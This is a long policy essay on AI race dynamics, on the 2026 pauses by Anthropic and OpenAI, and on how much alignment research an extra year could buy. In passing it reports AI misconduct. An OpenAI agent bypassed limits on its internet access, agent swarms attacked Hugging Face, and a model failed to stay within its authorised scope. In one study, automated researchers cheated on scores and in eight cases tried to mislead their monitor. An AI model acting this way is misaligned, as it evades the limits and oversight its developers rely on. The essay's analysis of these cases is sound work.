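Amodei expects American companies to slow down if their rivals are delayed. At Davos in January 2026, he said he expected AI to take one or two years but would prefer the five to ten that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expected. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said he "could just slow down", he answered that he couldn't, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, because adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If America stopped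 selling them chips, he said, it would become a "competition between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

Amodei claimed that China keeps American companies from slowing down, and that they would manage to slow down if China were further behind. A simple model of a technology race helps show when that would be true.

### How a lead limits caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams are when they race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster,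 and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can still win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

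*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can take precautions only up to Δ/*e* before the runner-up is better off cutting corners to overtake it. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. The leader's safety level is therefore *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*). The paper also gives Δ/*e* as this level, and explains that beyond this point the runner-up's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

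With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.8, for example, the limit is 0.125. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.1 if it stayed behind. The leader would respond by cutting its own safety a little, and the two would keep cutting in turn until the leader reached 0.125. At that point, the runner-up expects a payoff of 0.025 whether or not it overtakes. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its choice alone.

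More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the paper's formula gives a two-in-three chance of disaster with two teams and a five-in-six chance with five. The race is also more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. If two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster falls to one in two. AI developers publish test scores and can try each other's products, so their situation is closer to the more dangerous case.

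The model is crude. It has a single finish line, and precautions always reduce speed at the same rate. But it shows that a leader can be cautious only in proportion to the size of its lead, and only when the competitor behind isn't too bothered by losing.

### Two rivals at once

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, though they mentioned that one could vary it. The following extension, which is not in their paper, uses invented numbers to give different enmities to two rivals of a leading American company. One rival is another American company, which is only 0.05 behind but has an enmity of 0.2, because it would not be very upset if the leader succeeded. The other is a Chinese company with an enmity of 0.8. The leader has to avoid tempting either rival, so its safety is the lowest of 1, Δ/*e* for the American rival and Δ/*e* for the Chinese one.

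The domestic rival is 0.05 behind the leader, which limits the leader's safety to 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25. If the foreign rival is 0.1 behind, it sets a stricter limit of 0.125. If chip controls widened the leader's lead over the foreign rival to 0.2, the foreign limit would rise to 0.25 and the leader could double its safety. Widening that lead again, to 0.4, would raise the foreign limit to 0.5, but the leader's safety would stay at 0.25 because the domestic rival would still be 0.05 behind.

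| Lead over the foreign rival | Safety if the American companies compete | Safety if they bind themselves not to overtake one another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last column shows what would happen if Amodei and Hassabis did reach an agreement. Together, a domestic agreement and the second increase in the lead over the foreign rival double the leader's safety. The agreement makes no difference while the foreign rival is close, and without it the second increase doesn't help either. Even the company that promised not to overtake would gain, because a disaster would hurt it too. With a lead of 0.4 over the foreign rival, its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

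More generally, the foreign rival limits the leader only if the ratio of the leader's lead over the foreign rival to its lead over the domestic rival is smaller than the ratio of foreign to domestic enmity. Nobody has measured enmity, but there is some evidence about the leads.

### The nearest rival is usually American

Epoch AI reports that every model to top its Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024, and that by about June 2026 the top position had changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, a little over three months by Epoch AI's count.

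These figures overstate the turnover between companies, because the record often passes from one model to another by the same company. The first five record-setting reasoning models on a list from Epoch AI are OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. Only two of those four changes of model were also changes of company. Even so, Google held the record for only 16 days in spring 2025 before OpenAI took it back.

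Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the domestic lead is roughly seven weeks and the foreign lead roughly seven months, the foreign lead is a little over four times as long. Chinese developers would then limit the leader's caution only if they minded an American victory more than four times as much as another American company did. That is possible, given what governments believe is at stake. But the lead over China may already be long enough that the domestic rival sets the limit, in which case delaying Chinese developers further would not make the leader more careful.

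### Promises that depend on competitors

Some companies have written conditions of this kind into their policies. Anthropic used to promise to delay developing or releasing a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It will now hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*). Anthropic's caution depends on its lead, as it does in the model, so if OpenAI drew level, Anthropic could invoke the exception even if China was far behind.

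The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This condition also applies whether the competitor is American or Chinese.

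Companies have sensible reasons for such clauses. A careful company that stops while a careless one continues may ensure that the careless one builds the dangerous system. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), illustrates this with made-up odds. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent when Anthropic moves quickly and 60 per cent when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every company can reason this way, including the one that the others consider careless.

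### The pauses of 2026

American developers did slow down several times in 2026, more than their policies or the model would lead one to expect.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | Fear of what the public could do with it |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face and the cyber abilities of its next model |
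| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards | An agent that got round limits on its internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment, with no incident |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported on the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That month OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

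None of the reasons in the table is a longer lead over China. OpenAI's pauses followed specific failures, and it would have had good reason to stop even if Chinese companies had been only a month behind. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying Mythos, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article. A several-month lead over other American companies may have made that delay easier to accept.

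The November delay is the best test, because no incident forced it. Anthropic postponed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the parameters that make up the model) against theft. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". It is nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, but only about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. According to WPXI, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve did before.

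Chip controls may have made this delay possible. RogerDearnaley suspects that American companies worry less about rivals catching up now that they have made distillation harder and Chinese developers have started to fall behind. The timing gives limited support to a link with chip controls. Anthropic disclosed its decision to delay pretraining by more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, more than three weeks before the rule on overseas data centres took effect, although it may have known that the rule was coming. The delay also had a competitive benefit. Anyone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself, so time spent protecting them helps to preserve Anthropic's lead.

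Outsiders also can't easily check how much Anthropic has slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in early November. Another commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to later stages of training anyway. The company probably did change its schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. But that doesn't show how much later its next model will be.

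Anthropic made other changes that are harder to explain as normal scheduling. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its systems for detecting misuse improve. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving staff to safety work is a real use of the lead, because those staff are no longer directly making the next model more capable.

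### Two weeks alone, two or three months together

One of Anthropic's new rules gives a rough idea of how much domestic competition limits the company. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the wait may get longer. But he wants Congress to make every leading developer, including Anthropic's competitors, wait 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long.

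This comparison is suggestive at best, since people often ask legislators for more than they expect to get. A leader might also want everyone to slow down to preserve its lead. Tech Trenches notes that a newly listed company that has just raised $81 billion can bear government testing and long waits more easily than a smaller competitor can. It also mentions a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed a much stronger law.

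Anthropic has repeatedly called for collective restraint. In June 2026, it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reports. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's pledge that month as applying only if every rival did the same. In September, Amodei set out a three-step plan, and Anthropic committed to only one step without waiting for others, which was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's so they could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Amodei left limits on the pace of progress for companies to agree on together, and warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

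American competition law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by several companies to delay their products could look like a cartel. Even if China fell years behind, Amodei and Hassabis could not simply agree between themselves to slow down. Lawyers have begun to publish advice on the problem, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

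Amodei's answer to the prediction that competitors will undercut a careful leader is that they sometimes copy good practices, a process he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In the model's terms, a careful team then gives up less capability by taking precautions, because it attracts better staff. Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the delay either. Its shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

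OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, which supports Amodei's view. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. A company that thinks its influence on safety depends on its lead will hesitate to give up that lead for safety. thezvi replies that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect is weaker.

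Money may also discourage the front-runners from slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was telling investors that it might eventually serve a market worth $30 trillion. He thinks regulation should shape the companies' incentives and doubts that they should police themselves. Constantin reports that, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models. If one company is slowing its use of AI to build AI while another is advertising the results, this suggests that Amodei and Hassabis have not yet agreed to slow down together. Amodei's prediction at Davos, however, assumed that America would stop selling chips to China, and the US government was easing its export controls at the time.

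### Can America slow down and stay ahead?

A law would avoid the problem of domestic competition because American competitors would all have to wait the same 60 days. The remaining question is how much of the lead over China that wait would use up.

Modest safety rules would use up almost none of the front-runners' lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, considers laws that require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. He estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. Even if a company had to spend $25 million on similar work, that would be about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that paperwork,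 staff and delays would raise the total to about 1 per cent. He allows another 1 per cent for later demands, such as outside audits and devices that verify where chips are.

Alexander starts from an American compute advantage of ten to one, which these costs would reduce to about 9.8 to one. If each doubling of compute adds three and a quarter months of lead, that reduction would shorten the lead by about three days. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that large-scale chip exports could cut the advantage to about two to one, which would shorten the lead by about seven and a half months at the same rate. He argues that people who oppose safety rules because of China but support chip sales to China have their priorities backwards.

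He is probably right about the laws he considers, but they don't slow AI much. Amodei's proposal would slow it more, because it includes a wait of two or three months and would let regulators block models that cross certain thresholds without matching safeguards. ChinaTalk examines slowdowns closer to this size and concludes that America could absorb them too.

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the government restricts what companies can use, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. The lead shrinks, but less than one might expect, because each further step in capability requires a multiple of the compute used for the previous step. As a rough illustration using the Institute for Progress's figures, if American developers gave up half their compute, their compute advantage over Chinese developers would fall from 16 to one to eight to one. They would lose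 one doubling, or about three and a quarter months of the 13-month lead they would have without copying. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose six and a half months. If copying still let Chinese developers close half of any lead, American developers would end up about five months ahead in the first case and a little over three in the second.

In the second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but delay releasing each new model so they can test it longer. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies held their models for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, which is roughly the advantage they get from copying. The gap between the best models on each side might hardly change, or could even grow.

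A follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader does, because the leader produces less for it to copy. Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind, with progress measured in months at the leader's normal speed. If the leader works at half speed for a year, it makes six months of progress. A follower that copied nothing would make twelve, cutting the lead to one month. But if half of the follower's usual progress comes from copying the leader's latest advances, it makes six months of progress on its own and three by copying, which leaves the leader four months ahead.

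This example is a little too favourable to the leader. A follower seven months behind still has existing models and published techniques that it hasn't fully used. If it could copy at its usual rate for the first seven months and only then felt the slowdown, the lead would fall to a little over two months. It could also get more out of old models by training on them more cleverly. But copying becomes less useful as a follower catches up, since a model can learn little from one that is no better.

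Stopping distillation therefore has mixed effects on how much the leader can slow down. It should lengthen the lead, perhaps considerably. But a follower that copies less also slows down less when the leader does, so each month the leader delays for safety uses up more of that lead.

The two scenarios also protect against different dangers. A release delay keeps a powerful model away from criminals for longer and gives the company time to find flaws before millions of people use it. It does much less to protect against a model that escapes its developer's control before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a six-month wait before selling them would not have stopped the attack. To gain time against loss of control, companies have to slow down training or limit what they let new models do inside the company. ChinaTalk's first scenario involves this kind of slowdown,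 and it uses up more of the lead than the second.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China. This seems right for moderate slowdowns, as long as the rules apply to every leading American company. It also suggests a more plausible way for chip controls to improve safety than the one Amodei described at Davos. A longer lead over China may do little to make any one company more careful, but it can weaken the main political argument against a law that would make them all more careful. Amodei uses the lead this way in his November essay. According to thezvi, he argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, and he asks Congress to pass three chip bills. thezvi thinks the lead leaves even more room for caution than Amodei does.

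So far, the White House has not treated the lead as a reason to slow down. In late September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A few days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. When Amodei called for a legal speed limit in November, he named no bill or sponsor.

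## How much could alignment research gain from an extra year?

If the leading American companies slowed down for a year, by law or by agreement, they could spend the time on alignment research. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the time would go into aligning models with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing, and "operational excellence", or running the process without careless mistakes.

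Some of that work is mundane. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei has traced incidents at Anthropic partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. A careful team could probably fix a fault like that in weeks. The gains from a whole year are much harder to estimate, and Amodei gives no figure.

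### One researcher's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives figures in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). It describes four plans that depend on how much time people are willing to secure for safety, and a fifth case in which almost nobody tries.

| Plan | Who secures the time | Time for safety | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety work while capability rises slowly |
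| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading company, by spending its lead | 2 to 9 months | Rapid safety work, then a possibly makeshift handover of further AI development to AI systems |
| D | Nobody, though a small team inside a company gets some compute | Almost none | The team gets what safety research it can out of the models and prepares for a handover |
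| E | Nobody | None | The few people who are worried try to build political support |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Time accounts for only part of this 68-percentage-point difference, because Plan A also assumes cooperative governments and heavy investment in safety. If time explained the whole difference and every year counted equally, each of the ten years would be worth a little under seven points. Neither assumption is likely to hold. The first year might be worth far more than the tenth, since researchers would presumably do the most useful work first, or far less, if the important results took five years to reach.

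These are one researcher's judgements about something that has never happened, and other people start from very different figures. Infobae mentions an Anthropic safety lead who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent. That is a narrower outcome than a takeover, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The starting figure matters because if the risk without a slowdown were 10 per cent, research could lower it by at most ten points.

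The lead times are more useful than the risk figures for judging chip controls. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by one to seven months, which is roughly the scale of Plan C, while Plan B requires at least a full year. However, a company following Plan C can use only its lead over its nearest rival, and the leading American companies are about seven weeks apart, just under the two-month minimum in Greenblatt's range. A longer Chinese delay would help mainly under Plan B, in which the government could hold back every American company at once. Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D, in which AI companies' staff and leaders largely decide how much safety work gets done.

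### What can be hurried

An extra year is valuable only for alignment research that needs that much time. If a company could get the same results in a month by hiring more people or buying more chips, it wouldn't need to slow down.

A lot of alignment research seems to be limited more by staff than by time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of people holds the field back, because they have far more promising ideas than researchers to work on them. Twenty teams can test twenty independent ideas in the time one team needs to test one. A company can relieve this shortage by moving staff from capability work, as Anthropic has done. That also slows capability work, but the safety research benefits from the extra staff, not from the extra time.

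Other work needs calendar time. Some failures appear only after a long time or when many AI systems interact. In the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents went wrong together, which a short test of a single model would not have revealed. To check whether a change in training prevents such behaviour, researchers have to let the agents run at least as long as the behaviour took to appear, then study the outcome before they can sensibly choose the next change. More chips allow more runs at once, but researchers still have to wait for the results.

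Companies also learn by watching how models behave in public use, so the way a company slows down affects how much it learns. If it holds back a finished model for six months, it keeps the model away from criminals but loses six months of evidence from ordinary users. It would keep getting evidence if it instead stopped training stronger models and continued to sell its current ones. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, which suggests that researchers could keep learning from them for some time.

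### What automated researchers have done

AI systems can now do part of the work that depends on people. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. The work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

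| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because a trick disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false |
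| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents wrote a survey of published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and applied it to a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the retrained model, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used test questions or copied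 a stronger model's answers.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a perfect score on a test is 1, that share is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 0.30 of a possible 0.40, or 75 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests. A method that does well on some tests and badly on others scores lower on this measure than on an ordinary average. With shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57, while the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.40.

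The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every case. In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, so this is a small example of AI helping to align a more capable successor.

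The improvements had some drawbacks. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with so few test questions, a drop had to reach roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. The model's ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance.

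The study also compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers.

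Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents could see how a method performed and try again, while the people submitted an idea and could not improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and more at stake, might have done better than the 28 who took part. The study does establish that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, so they may not need much guidance on problems of this kind.

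### More work in a month, but not more months

The agents could test 150 methods in two days because each trial was short. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to take longer, since some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each trial took five days, five agents would need 30 rounds, or 150 days, to try 150 methods. Fifty agents could finish in three rounds, or 15 days, but they would have only two chances to learn from earlier results instead of 29. Learning from earlier results seems to help. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's findings on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap instead of 23.3 per cent, although this was a single run.

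AI tools let researchers do more in a month, but they do not necessarily make time less scarce, because they also speed up capability work. Suppose a safety programme needs 24 months, made up of 18 months of work that AI can speed up and six months of waiting that nothing can shorten. If a dangerous capability is also 24 months away without AI help, the programme finishes just in time. If AI speeds up capability work and the 18 months of safety work by the same factor, the programme finishes too late, because the six months of waiting do not shrink.

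| Speed-up from AI | Dangerous capability arrives after | Safety programme finishes after | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months | None |
| 2 times | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 10.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 7.8 months | 5.4 months |

The safety programme gets faster in every row but still falls further behind. With *w* months of unavoidable waiting and a speed-up of *s*, the delay needed is *w*(1 − 1/*s*), which grows towards *w* as *s* rises but never exceeds it. Capability work involves waiting too, because training runs are long and data centres take time to build. If three of the 24 months before the dangerous capability were also waiting, every figure in the last column would halve. The example also favours safety research by applying the same speed-up to both kinds of work, whereas Chen and colleagues expect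 alignment to speed up less than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

A company would gain most by using AI to speed up safety work while slowing capability work. If the capability in the example stayed 24 months away while safety work went four times as fast, the programme would finish 13.5 months early. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small step in this direction because, as worded, it bars the company from using a new model for capability research but not for safety research.

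### A year now or a year later

If AI will make safety researchers more productive, it may be better to save the extra year until it does. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for forecasting how advanced AI could change society, made a broader case for waiting in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He agreed with the 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction, but not with the earlier open letter calling for a six-month pause. He expects AI to advance much faster once it can automate AI research. At about the same time, it may be able to hack the servers it runs on and undermine its developers' safeguards. He argued that having six months for alignment work at that stage instead of two, or two years instead of two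 months, could make an enormous difference. He also thought governments would be more willing to act once the danger was obvious.

Shulman also worries that an early pause could use up the chance of a later one. If only the companies that worry about extinction stopped, those that worry least would gain ground. If only some countries stopped training large models, the others could catch up while they built chip factories and data centres. The leader would then have less time to spare when it mattered most. He might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

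Supporters of an early pause reply that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment. AI keeps improving while governments write rules, set up monitoring and negotiate with one another, so people who wait for proof of danger may get it too late. Supporters also think that one pause would make another easier, because the institutions would already exist and people would know that stopping was possible.

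A little algebra helps to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose an early pause and a late pause would be equally long, and each month of the late one is worth *s* times as much as a month of the early one. Let *p* be the chance of a late pause if there is no early one, and *q* the chance if there is. Measured in early months, each month of pausing early is worth 1 + *qs*, and holding out for the late pause is worth *ps*. Pausing early is therefore better if

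1 + *qs* > *ps*, or *p* − *q* < 1/*s*.

If a late month is worth three early ones, an early pause does harm only if it lowers the chance of a late pause by more than 33 percentage points. If a late month is worth ten early ones, an early pause does harm if it lowers that chance by more than ten points. If an early pause makes a late pause more likely, as its supporters believe, it is worth having no matter how valuable late months are.

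There is little evidence about how one pause affects the next. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and stopped more of its work in September, so the first pause clearly didn't make it unwilling to stop again. But both pauses followed specific incidents, and pausing for two weeks means giving up far less than pausing for a year would.

There is better evidence that early research accumulates. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey of published work in one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. In the main study, 98 per cent of the agents' methods for sycophancy followed an approach that people had published in 2023, the year that Amodei considers too early for a pause. So findings about weak models can still be useful years later, as these were to the agents after three years. That doesn't mean a pause in 2023 would have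 produced many more of them.

The case for delaying a pause has also weakened. Shulman wanted to hold off until AI was speeding up AI research, and Amodei now says this is starting to happen across the industry. If he is right, a slowdown in 2027 would no longer be early.

### Whether the results reach a rival

Even if American companies learned to build a dangerous system safely, a Chinese company could still build one unsafely. American research would reduce that danger only if the Chinese company could use the results and chose to.

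Present evidence suggests that a Chinese developer could use many of these methods. Three of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied were in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series. In a longer trial, the agents reduced all ten failures together in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter GLM model from Z.AI. Most of the methods train a model on its own answers, so a developer doesn't need access to a stronger American model. It also doesn't need many chips to work at the scale of the main study. Using the methods on a frontier model would take far more computing power, which chip controls might make a Chinese company less willing to spare.

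Lead time matters even if American companies never slow down. Suppose an American company reaches a dangerous capability, takes five months to find a way of controlling it and publishes the method at once. A rival seven months behind would have the method two months before it needed it, while a rival three months behind would reach the capability two months before the method was available. This benefit depends on publication, and American companies may keep a method secret if it reveals how they train their best models.

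Whether a rival would adopt the method is much less certain. The agents' defences against jailbreaks relied partly on techniques that were public by 2024, yet the DeepSeek model that the American government tested still complied with nearly all malicious requests, so a lack of published methods probably wasn't the main reason. Developers have a commercial interest in preventing hallucination and prompt injection, because customers notice these failures. They have less reason to use computing power to prevent power seeking, or to accept a model that follows instructions slightly less well in exchange for that protection, because no customer has yet encountered this danger. Even if a rival adopted the method, users could strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model.

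### If there is no method to find

All these calculations assume that a year of work would make real progress on alignment. Some critics doubt that anybody has a method that could work on systems far more capable than people. If they are right, an extra year might only postpone the same outcome.

Statements from people at Anthropic give them some support. Amodei admits that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, and Infobae reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, said there was no plan. thezvi complains that Amodei never argues for his claim that careful engineering can make the risks very small. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The dispute is about whether the same approach will work on much stronger ones.

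The automated researchers don't settle this, because they need a test to measure their progress. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has tests for failures that are still unknown, or that are too minor in current models to attract attention but could be dangerous in later ones. The study also leaves out research whose results are hard for people to judge, where automated researchers' mistakes could go unnoticed and they might even exploit the difficulty of checking their work. Agents in the study cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, usually by retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and in eight cases they tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods reported as successful involved cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

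As an invented example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is very hard, in which case the risk is 50 per cent. The overall risk is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50, or 9.5 per cent. If a year of research cuts the risk in the easy case to 1 per cent and does nothing in the hard case, the overall risk falls to 5.9 per cent. That is a large improvement, but about 85 per cent of the remaining risk now comes from the hard case.

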